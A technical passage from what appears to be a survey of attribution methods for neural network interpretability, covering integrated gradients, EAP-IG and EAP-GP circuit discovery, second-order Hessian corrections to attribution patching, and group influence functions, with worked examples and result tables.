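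The estimate also depends on where in each step the slope is measured. The slopes at the ends of the four steps (1, 2, 3 and 4) sum to 0.364, which is 24 percent too low. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason. The two methods take the same amount of compute, but doubling the number of steps cuts the midpoint error to about a quarter and only halves the endpoint error.

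Path averaging also works across kinks. When x goes from 2 to 0 in the earlier function min(x, 1), the gradient at the start predicts no change. With four steps, the slopes at the midpoints are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.5, by the change in x, −2, gives the exact effect, −1. The exception is a path that runs along a kink instead of crossing it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that gradients may not exist along the path for functions such as max(a, b). If a and b go from 1 to 0 together, they are equal the whole way, so the scores depend on how the software handles ties.

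### What completeness guarantees

For an input x and a baseline b, the integrated gradients score of feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

All the features move together from the baseline to their actual values. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness applies to the sum, so a single score need not equal the effect of deleting that feature.

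Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path, x₁ is always smaller, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley value gives them 0.5 each. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but neither pair of scores matches the effect of deleting each feature on its own, since setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

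*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) applies integrated gradients twice, which splits each feature's score into one part for every feature, including itself. If the features contribute separately, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the parts that link different features are zero and each score equals the effect of deleting that feature. For a × b, with both equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, all four parts are 0.25. Each feature's score is then 0.5, although deleting either one lowers the output by 1.

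Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may lose this symmetry. For example, if the output is a × b, lowering a to zero before b gives a the whole effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance. When a model has many features, none of these axioms requires a feature's score to match the effect of deleting only that feature, so the proofs aren't evidence that it does.

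### Moving one component or all of them

For model components, "integrated gradients" can refer to two calculations. The first moves a single component from its current activation to the replacement and takes everything else from the original prompt, so the average approaches the exact effect of patching that component. The second moves all the components together and divides the joint effect among them. For four outputs, the table shows the estimated effect of setting a to 0.

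| Output | Starting a and b | Gradient at the start | a moves alone (exact effect) | a and b move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a × b | 1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| min(a, b) | 3 and 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| min(a + b, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, a and b are backups for each other. Moving them together shows that they matter, but measuring the exact effect of removing either one alone does not. The joint path can therefore be more useful for finding redundant components, even though it estimates their individual effects less accurately.

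Moving all the components together in ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes in total, while moving them separately takes that many for each component. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang estimate that separate paths would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task. Activation patching measures the same effects exactly with one forward pass per head, so using separate paths saves no computation and is mainly useful for checking the theory.

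Zhang and Wang ran this check on smaller models. The table gives the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Ten steps, each head separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 44.1% | 33.0% |
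| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

The last four errors are puzzling, because the method should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was still about 19 percent with roughly 40 steps. On the factual prompts, a method that adds second-order terms at several points left almost the same errors as path averaging, which suggests that most of the remaining gap isn't linearisation error. The path and the exact test may have differed in some detail, such as which prompt supplied the other activations.

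### Baselines and step counts for inputs

For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score isn't enough, because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and the attributions could then reflect those changes. They suggest a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for text. No real token has a vector of zeros, but they argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

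An unsuitable baseline can hide important features. Any feature that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel never gets credit, even if the network is recognising a dark spot. The baseline also has to match the value that the deletion test substitutes for deleted features, which it did not in the ROAR experiments described earlier.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5 percent of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because that model was highly nonlinear. Too few steps can miss a sudden change entirely. Suppose an output jumps from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0.55 to 0.60 and is flat elsewhere. If the path from x = 0 to x = 1 is split into four equal steps, their midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The gradient is zero at all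 four, so the estimated change is zero.

They advise comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b) and adding steps if the two differ. This check would catch the missed jump but not errors that cancel. For example, let f be σ(u) − σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and both inputs go from 0 to 4. A single gradient at the baseline gives scores of 1 and −1. Their sum is correctly zero, but each score is about twice as large as it should be.

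### EAP-IG: blending two prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adapted path averaging to circuits. Its method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), mixes the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each mixture. For each edge, it averages the gradients across these runs and multiplies the average by the difference between the two prompts' activations. KL divergence can also serve as the metric, because its gradient is non-zero on the mixtures.

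EAP-IG moves all the components together, so it doesn't estimate their separate effects. It also isn't an exact integral for activations, because an activation may not move in a straight line when the token vectors do. Suppose a model computes h = x² and then f = h². As x goes from 0 to 1, so does h. The slope of f with respect to h is 2h, or 2x², which averages 2/3 over evenly spaced values of x. EAP-IG would therefore give h a score of 2/3, but patching h from 0 to 1 changes f by 1.

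Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges.

- When choosing a later year, EAP-IG circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than attribution patching circuits of the same small size.
- When naming the country for a capital city, they were at least 0.2 more faithful at every size.
- For subject–verb agreement, attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly.
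- On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with exact effects on every task, always higher than attribution patching's. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and its rank correlation over all edges, which depends mostly on the many edges with little effect, was significantly worse. It agreed better with exact patching only among roughly the top 50 edges.

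Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough, and they used five to be safe. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses five. Averaging just two gradients, one from each unmixed prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. This may be because two gradients can already give a close estimate. For the logistic function, averaging the slopes at 0 and 4 gives an estimate of 0.535 for the change between them, which is only 11 percent too high. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using some information about the far end of the path, and little from computing the integral accurately.

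### EAP-GP: a path that avoids flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that a straight path puts too many steps in saturated regions. For one edge on IOI, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. At each step, their method moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output with the corrupted activation. The table compares circuits in GPT-2 Small that keep 2.5 percent of the edges.

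| Method | Faithfulness, IOI | Faithfulness, later year | Time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

The improvement on IOI is large, but it doesn't show that EAP-GP estimates exact effects more accurately. The gradient is zero where the output is flat, and a correct average has to include those zeros. For the logistic function between 4 and 0, averaging only the slopes at 0.5 and 1.5 overestimates the change by 59 percent. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient along a curved path by the straight-line difference between the activations, so the result isn't the integral along either path. In some cases faithfulness fell with more than five steps, whereas a numerical integral should become more accurate with more steps. EAP-GP is better understood as a way to rank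 edges for a circuit than as an estimate of their exact effects.

### How much the circuits vary

Path averaging doesn't remove differences between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which they attribute to approximation noise. Attribution patching also produced smaller means, which inflates the ratio of standard deviation to mean. The comparison didn't include EAP-IG, so it doesn't show whether path averaging reduces the noise.

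They then used EAP-IG to find circuits from 100 resampled sets of prompts for each of three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the average was about 0.8. Resampling leaves out about a third of the original prompts and repeats others, which may explain the lower overlap.

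The choice of method could matter even more. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit came from blending prompts, with average activations as the replacement. Another came from moving the activations directly, with replacements from the corrupted prompt. The circuits had 28 and 17 edges and shared only about four. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so very different circuits can reproduce the model's answers about equally well. The low overlaps on IOI are less informative because every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of the prompts.

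Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8.

### Unfamiliar points along the path

An equal mixture of the vectors for "Mary" and "John" is not the vector of any token, so a model may process it in ways it never processes real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with interventions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's normal activations fill a circle, combining one coordinate from one activation with the other coordinate from another can produce a point outside it. They found unusual activations with three common intervention methods. Some departures from normal activations are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can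 activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't use.

When only one component moves, such points can't bias the integral, because the total change depends only on the path's endpoints, though they may make more steps necessary. When all components move together, the total is still correct, but how it is divided among them depends on the slopes along the path. For example, suppose the output is 4a(1 − a)(a − b), and a and b both go from 1 to 0. The output is zero at both ends, and it stays zero if either a or b alone is set to 0. Path averaging nevertheless gives one of them a score of 0.67 and the other −0.67, entirely because of the intermediate points. The scores correctly sum to zero, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

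### Paths between datasets

For training data, the path has to connect two datasets. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) keeps every training input but replaces the labels with baseline labels, then moves each label gradually to its actual value. At each point, the method calculates how a small change in each label would alter the trained model's loss on a test example. Adding up these effects along the path gives each training example a score. In theory, the scores sum to the test loss after training on the real labels minus the test loss after training on the baseline labels.

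Yang and colleagues show that, for common losses, an ordinary influence function is the one-step version of this method, with the model's own predictions as the baseline labels. A training example that the model fits perfectly therefore scores zero, however useful it was. To avoid this, they briefly train the model to do worse on the test example while still fitting the training data, and use its new predictions as the baseline. Instead of fully retraining the model at each point along the path, they make one pass through the data, so the resulting models are approximate.

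| Data | Integrated Influence | Influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, noise mainly in the test labels | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 |
| Linear regression, equal noise in both | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| Linear regression, noise mainly in the training labels | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.138 |

The numbers are LDS values. Integrated Influence did best in every row, by the largest margin when the test labels had little noise. With little noise, the model's predictions are often close to the test labels, where the slope of the test loss is near zero. The path begins at a model that does worse on the test example, where the slope is larger, so averaging along the path probably helps in the same way as escaping saturation.

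The digit scores are low for every method, including TRAK at 0.112. Yang and colleagues trained only one model on each of 5,000 random subsets, so noise between training runs may have limited how high any method could score. The test also removes examples, whereas Integrated Influence estimates the effect of changing their labels.

TracIn instead follows a path through training time. In the earlier toy model, the single number θ starts at 0, goes to 1 after the first example and reaches 2.5 after the second. The table compares three ways of measuring how much each example raised the final θ.

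| Measure | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement during training | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowering both weights from 1 to 0 together | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Removing one example and retraining | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A path that follows the parameters through training compares the trained model with the untrained one and credits each example with the update it caused. Changing the examples' weights instead means retraining, so the result also includes how the second update changes the first example's contribution. Lowering one example's weight to 0 while the other stays at 1 gives the exact leave-one-out effect. But each step along that path needs another training run, whereas leaving the example out directly needs only one.

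## Adding second-order terms

Path averaging measures the gradient at many points between the old value and the new one. A second-order correction instead measures how fast the gradient changes at the old value and adds ½ δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate, where δ is the change in value and H is the Hessian at the old value. Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching this way. The correction removes most of the error on some tasks and very little on others, and it is hard to compute for many components at once.

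### Two backward passes

An activation of 4,096 numbers has a Hessian with almost 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the single number δᵀHδ. Two backward passes are enough to find it:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply each slope by the change in its quantity and add up the products. This gives the first-order estimate, ∇f·δ.
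3. Treat δ as fixed and run a second backward pass to find the slopes of ∇f·δ. These slopes are the Hessian-vector product, Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, add up the products and halve the result.

Suppose f = a²b, where a goes from 1 to 2 and b goes from 2 to 3. At the start, the slopes in a and b are 2ab = 4 and a² = 1. Both inputs change by 1, so the first-order estimate ∇f·δ is 2ab + a² = 5. The slopes of 2ab + a² at the start are 2b + 2a = 6 in a and 2a = 2 in b. Half their sum is the second-order term, 4, which raises the estimate to 9. The exact change is 12 − 2 = 10, and the remaining 1 is the third-order term.

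### One step or several

For the logistic function, the second derivative at x = 4 is −0.0170. When x goes from 4 to 0, the Hessian term is ½ × (−0.0170) × 16 = −0.136, which moves the estimate from −0.071 to −0.207. The exact change is −0.482, so the corrected estimate still misses more than half of it. When x goes from 0 to 4, the Hessian term is zero because the second derivative at 0 is zero.

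Splitting the change into K equal steps helps in both directions. At the start of each step, the multi-step method computes a new gradient and a new Hessian term, and it adds up the results:

Σₖ [∇f(uₖ)·δ/K + ½ δᵀH(uₖ)δ/K²],

where uₖ is the starting point of step k.

| Estimate | From 4 to 0 | From 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.071 | 1.000 |
| Hessian term, one step | −0.207 | 1.000 |
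| Two steps | −0.439 | 0.550 |
| Four steps | −0.479 | 0.491 |
| Exact change | −0.482 | 0.482 |

For the function u³, moving u from 0 to 1 in K equal steps leaves an error of exactly (1/K)³ in each step. The total error is therefore 1/K², which is 1 for one step, 1/4 for two and 1/16 for four. More generally, Zhang and Wang bound the error by L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), where L₃ again limits how quickly the Hessian varies along the path.

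Each second-order step takes two backward passes, so path averaging can use twice as many points for the same number of passes. For u³, one second-order step has an error of 1, while two gradients at midpoints have an error of 1/16. Zhang and Wang compared five second-order steps with ten steps of path averaging on nine combinations of model and task. The methods were statistically tied on seven, and the second-order method did slightly better on the other two, for example 3.0 against 3.3 percent on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. Hessian terms therefore have no clear advantage in accuracy over ordinary gradients at several points.

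### Correcting many components at once

The correction saves computation only if all the components share the same passes, because a separate second backward pass for each component would take longer than the forward pass that measures that component's exact effect. According to their appendix, Zhang and Wang compute one Hessian-vector product for all components and get each component's correction from it. Their timings are consistent with this. The correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all the components of Pythia-410M together, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

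That shortcut brings in the cross terms between components. Suppose the output is a × b, and patching changes each from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate for patching a alone is −1, which is exact. The shared product adds ½ × (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 0.5 because it includes the change in b. The "corrected" estimate for a is then −0.5, which is half the joint effect of patching a and b.

Multiplying the changes by random signs and averaging the results can remove the cross terms. The product gives a correction of 0.5 for a when the two signs agree and −0.5 when they differ, so the average is zero, which is correct. With thousands of components, the average must include enough random draws for the cross terms to cancel. Zhang and colleagues use estimators of this kind for comparison in their later work on exact measurements.

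It is unclear how much the cross terms affect the published results. Zhang and Wang say the five-step method takes ten backward passes per head, the same as ten-step path averaging. Yet they ran it on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, where they consider path averaging infeasible. The easiest explanation is that the heads shared passes, which would introduce cross terms. But large cross terms would have made the estimates for single heads worse, and many of those estimates improved a great deal.

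### Results on fourteen combinations of model and task

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters from five families. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
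| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
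| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The results depend more on the task than on model size. On IOI, five steps removed 60 to 84 percent of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. On factual prompts, where the initial errors were largest, they removed only 6 to 23 percent. The 0.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B deserves little weight, because Zhang and Wang describe the task behind that figure as incompatible with the model's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers.

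On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots, as described earlier. Shorter steps brought the error back below that of the plain gradient, but using more than ten gave little further improvement. A single step can therefore make the estimates worse, and checking for this directly requires exact tests or more steps.

The GPT-2 head described earlier, L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero), detects repeated names. It ranks seventh by exact patching but 27th by gradient. One second-order step raised its estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, closer to the exact effect of 0.77, and its rank to 12th. Corrections like this raised the share of the true top ten heads among the estimated top ten from 80 to 90 percent, and the equivalent share for the top 20 from 95 to 100 percent. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed (Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, went from 0.568 to 0.567), so the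 gain came from a few heads near the cut-off.

Zhang and Wang also built circuits from corrected scores for single edges and tested them on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. In five of six settings, the five-step method's circuits matched the full model's behaviour more closely than those from attribution patching or EAP-IG. None of the six settings used Llama-3.1-8B, and in an earlier version of the paper the five-step method did much worse than attribution patching on IOI in that model, with a deviation of 0.38 against 0.03.

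Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the effect of patching one component alone. If attention self-repair masks a component's importance under exact patching, the problem that *GIM* (2025) addresses, adding second-order terms will not fix this.

### Why the headline figures are higher

In Zhang and Wang's table, a single step reduced the error on the top five heads by 4 to 62 percent in twelve of the fourteen combinations and by 92 percent in the doubtful Gemma case, and increased it in Pythia-410M. The median reduction is about 26 percent. These results contradict their statement that a single step cuts the error by 72 to 90 percent.

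The higher figures match a different measure in the appendix, which takes the median over all heads and prompts instead of the average over the five most important heads. For factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error fell by 72 percent, but the top-five error fell by only 4 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reductions were 90 and 14 percent. Both sets of numbers can be correct because the correction greatly improves the estimates for the many heads with small effects but often does little for the few with large ones, which are usually the ones that matter to a researcher.

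### An error that more steps don't remove

Second-order correction does not remove the errors that remain after path averaging. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, ten steps of path averaging left an error of 63.9 percent, and five second-order steps left 64.4 percent. In their appendix, Zhang and Wang call the path average exact and treat it as the upper limit on accuracy. None of the appendices explains why this limit is so far from the measured effects.

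Using too few steps is unlikely to explain the gap from the measured effect. If it were the cause, two methods with different errors would have had to miss by the same amount. Path averaging on IOI in the same model also did no better with 35 or 40 steps than with ten. Both methods seem to converge to a value other than the measured effect.

The estimates and the exact tests may have used different surrounding activations. The paper's introduction describes patching clean activations into a corrupted run, but the appendix describes a path from clean to corrupted with every other head left clean. These are different interventions, as the earlier comparison of noising and denoising showed. Rounding is another possible cause, since Zhang and Wang kept only the gradients in full precision throughout. Moving all the heads together by mistake would also make the two methods agree with each other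 but not with the exact effects, though this is hard to reconcile with errors of only 3 percent on IOI in GPT-2.

To narrow down the source of the remaining error, one can run the model forward at the end of a head's path and compare the change in its output with the recorded exact effect. If the two differ, the path and the exact test are different interventions. If they match, the error must come from the gradients or the way the method adds them up. Until someone runs this check, the factual results are poor evidence of how well second-order terms can correct linearisation error, because much of the remaining error may have another source.

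### Curvature at the component and after it

A correction based only on a neuron's activation function would need no second backward pass. The chain rule explains why it fails. If a neuron turns its input z into y = φ(z), and the rest of the network turns y into an output F(y), the second derivative of the output with respect to z is

F″(y)·φ′(z)² + F′(y)·φ″(z).

The activation function's curvature, φ″, appears only in the second term. For φ(z) = z² and F(y) = y³ at z = 1, the two terms are 24 and 6, for a total of 30, while φ″ is only 2. In a real network, F′ differs from neuron to neuron and can be negative, so two neurons with the same φ″ can have errors of different sizes and opposite signs. An attention head's output doesn't pass through an activation function of its own, so all of its curvature comes from later parts of the network.

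For neurons, though, Zhang and Wang probably overstate how much of the error comes from later layers. In a model like Pythia-410M, patching a neuron before its activation function has the same exact effect as patching it after. But the median error was 35.2 percent before the function and 4.3 percent after it, so most of the typical error must come from the function itself. They found almost no correlation between φ″ and the total curvature, but differences in F′ could hide the relationship. The Hessian-vector product includes both terms, so the correction works whichever is larger.

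### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the Hessian term to flag untrustworthy estimates. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇f·δ|),

the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate. Despite the name, a high score means low reliability. For head L4H11 the score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that they use.

For the logistic function, R is 1.9 when the input changes from 4 to 0, which correctly indicates a poor estimate. When the input changes from 0 to 4, R is zero, although the estimate is more than twice the exact change. R measures only the first omitted term, so it can't detect errors that come entirely from later terms.

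On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components, including 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent. Only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16 percent of all components had such errors, compared with about 3 percent of unflagged components, so a low score is fairly good evidence that an estimate is not off by more than 50 percent.

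The score is less useful for ranking. Its AUC, the chance that a badly estimated component scores higher than a well estimated one, was 0.70. Sorting components only by whether they were flagged, with ties broken at random, would give 0.79, so the score's order within the flagged and unflagged groups must have been worse than random. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model, which suggests that most of the ranking errors involve components whose activations hardly change.

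They propose correcting only the flagged components. On IOI in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the compute. But the score already contains δᵀHδ, the only new number a single-step correction needs. Once R is computed for every component, correcting them all takes no extra compute, so the reported reduction can't include the compute for the score. It makes more sense to use the score to decide which components need several steps or an exact test.

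The best threshold also varies. At 0.3, the procedure flagged only 7 percent of components in a second experiment on Pythia-410M and reduced the median error by 10 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, it flagged 19 percent and reduced the median error by 30 percent.

### Integrated Hessians for interactions between inputs

For input features, second derivatives have mostly served to describe interactions. Applying integrated gradients twice, as Butler and colleagues do, gives the same scores as Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced. The score for a pair of different features i and j is

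δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt,

with the derivative taken at the baseline plus st times the total change. A feature's score with itself has a similar second-derivative term and also a first-derivative term, δᵢ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ds dt. All the scores together add up to the total change in the output.

Butler and colleagues tested this on 500 noisy samples from

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈.

The pair scores from a flexible model fitted to the samples recovered which features interact. For instance, x₄ appears on its own in the formula, so it should have no interactions. The scores still don't predict the effects of deletions, as the earlier example of a × b showed.

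Zhang and Wang tested Integrated Hessians as an alternative correction for attribution patching. On the nine tasks with smaller models, its error was 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than that of the five-step method. They attribute this to the weight it gives δᵀHδ, which is 1/4 instead of the 1/2 in the Taylor expansion. But the 1/4 weight applies only to the second-derivative term of the self-score. For f = u², with u going from 0 to 1, both terms of the self-score are 0.5, and they sum to the exact change of 1. Replacing the first term with the ordinary gradient at u = 0, which is zero, reduces the estimate to 0.5. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the full method than against this simplified use of it.

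### Second-order influence for groups of training examples

Influence functions contain an inverse Hessian, but they are still first-order estimates. Bae and colleagues describe an influence function as a first-order Taylor expansion in the weight of a training example. The Hessian measures how the training loss curves as the parameters change, and it is used to convert a small change in weight into a change in parameters. A second-order estimate would also have to account for how that conversion changes as the weight falls.

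The earlier example with training values of 1, 2, 3 and 6 makes the difference concrete. If w is the weight on the 6, the trained parameter is

θ = (6 + 6w)/(3 + w).

At w = 1, θ has slope 0.75 and second derivative −0.375. Removing the 6 changes θ by an estimated −0.75 under the influence function, or −0.94 with the second-order term added. The exact change is −1.

The second-order term is negligible for a single example in a large dataset, but it grows with the square of the share of the data removed. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) derives this term for groups. The method lowers the group's weight and raises the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total constant. If p is the group's share of the data, this reweighting multiplies the first-order estimate by 1/(1 − p). In the example, p is 1/4, so −0.75 becomes exactly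 −1.

The second-order term then compares the group's average curvature with that of the whole dataset. For a model with one parameter, let r be the ratio of the two, and let x be the sum of the ordinary influence estimates. The estimated change in the parameter is

x(1 − 2p + pr)/(1 − p)².

The table applies this to a group that makes up a fifth of the data, with a quadratic loss. All values are multiples of x.

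| Group's curvature relative to the dataset's | First order, rescaled | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Twice as high | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 4.5 times as high | 1.25 | 2.34 | 10 |

In the last row, the group supplies 90 percent of the curvature, like the ten copies of one example discussed earlier under group effects. The second-order estimate is nearly twice the first-order one but less than a quarter of the exact change. A second-order term therefore helps most with moderate interactions and can't replace retraining for groups of near-copies that supply most of the curvature in one direction.

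Basu and colleagues tested both estimates by retraining logistic regression models without groups of 1.6 to 60 percent of the data, mainly measuring the effect on one misclassified test example. On handwritten digits, the second-order term usually raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects by more than 40 percent when they removed over 36 percent of the data at random. It made little difference for small random groups. When every example in a group came from the same class, the term raised the correlation by at least 15 percent at every group size, as one would expect if similar examples share curvature.

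Searching for the most influential group with the second-order formula accounts for interactions between examples, which ranking them individually ignores. This search found groups with higher estimated influence than ranking did. But the estimates came from the same formula, so although the search worked, retraining would still be needed to check whether those groups are actually more influential.

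The method did not work on a neural network with two hidden layers. The first-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, although the second-order estimate was marginally better. The second-order term corrects for a large change in the data weights, but it relies on the same assumptions about the trained model as the first-order estimate. A more accurate expansion around the original parameters won't help if retraining ends in a different minimum, or if the damped Hessian poorly predicts how the parameters will move.

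## Combining gradient estimates with a limited number of exact tests

Path averaging and second-order terms improve many estimates but don't guarantee that any of them is accurate, so researchers still need some exact tests. They can usually run only a few. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, so 256 tests would cover fewer than 2 percent of them. Testing the neurons with the highest scores reveals inflated estimates but leaves the other 14,080 untested, including any with a large effect and a score near zero.

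### The cost of verified recall

In the Pythia experiments described earlier, Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes they needed to compute the estimates and then find the K largest effects by testing components in order of score. A perfect ranking would need only K tests.

Of the earlier components A to E, A has the largest effect but an estimate of zero. It is therefore tested last, so finding it takes five tests, or 10,000 when the 9,995 negligible components are added. B and C, which have the second and third largest effects, are found in the first two tests in both cases. One false negative can therefore make full recall take thousands more tests than partial recall.

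Computing this cost requires the exact effect of every component. It is useful for comparing methods on models where exhaustive tests are possible, but a researcher partway through testing a shortlist can't use it to decide whether to stop.

### Bounding the effects that a shortlist missed

Testing a random sample of the leftover components one at a time gives weak assurance, as the earlier example with 300 tests showed. Kramár and colleagues patch many leftovers at once instead:

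1. Set aside the components with the highest scores (1,024 in their example).
2. Patch a random subset of the rest, including each component with probability p, and measure the effect. Repeat this many times. They used a p of 1 or 3 percent.
3. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtract the average effect of those that don't.
4. Use a t-test to find the smallest effect size that the results rule out for each component. The largest of these limits is an upper bound on any single effect that the shortlist missed.

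Every run provides information about every leftover component, but the bound shrinks slowly, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Suppose there are 10,000 leftover components, p is 1 percent and the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. After 10,000 runs, each component has been in about 100 subsets, so its difference has a standard error of about 0.02. The largest of 10,000 such differences will be about 0.08 by chance, which puts the 95 percent bound at about 0.11.

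For a single pair of prompts, those 10,000 runs would have been enough to test every leftover exactly. The diagnostic saves many more runs when the researcher wants average effects over many pairs. With 100 pairs, exhaustive testing takes a million runs, but the diagnostic can draw a new pair for each run, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. Variation between pairs does add some noise. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the diagnostic found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompts, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept tightening as they added runs.

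The diagnostic assumes that effects are additive. If pairs of components interact, the expected difference for component i is

Δᵢ + p Σⱼ σᵢⱼ,

where σᵢⱼ is the amount by which the joint effect of i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two components that are backups for each other, like a and b in the earlier max(a, b), σ is −1, and with p at 1 percent the bias is only −0.01. But a component with 500 interactions of −0.02 each has a bias of −0.1, which could hide an effect of +0.1. Lowering p reduces the bias but also puts each component in fewer subsets.

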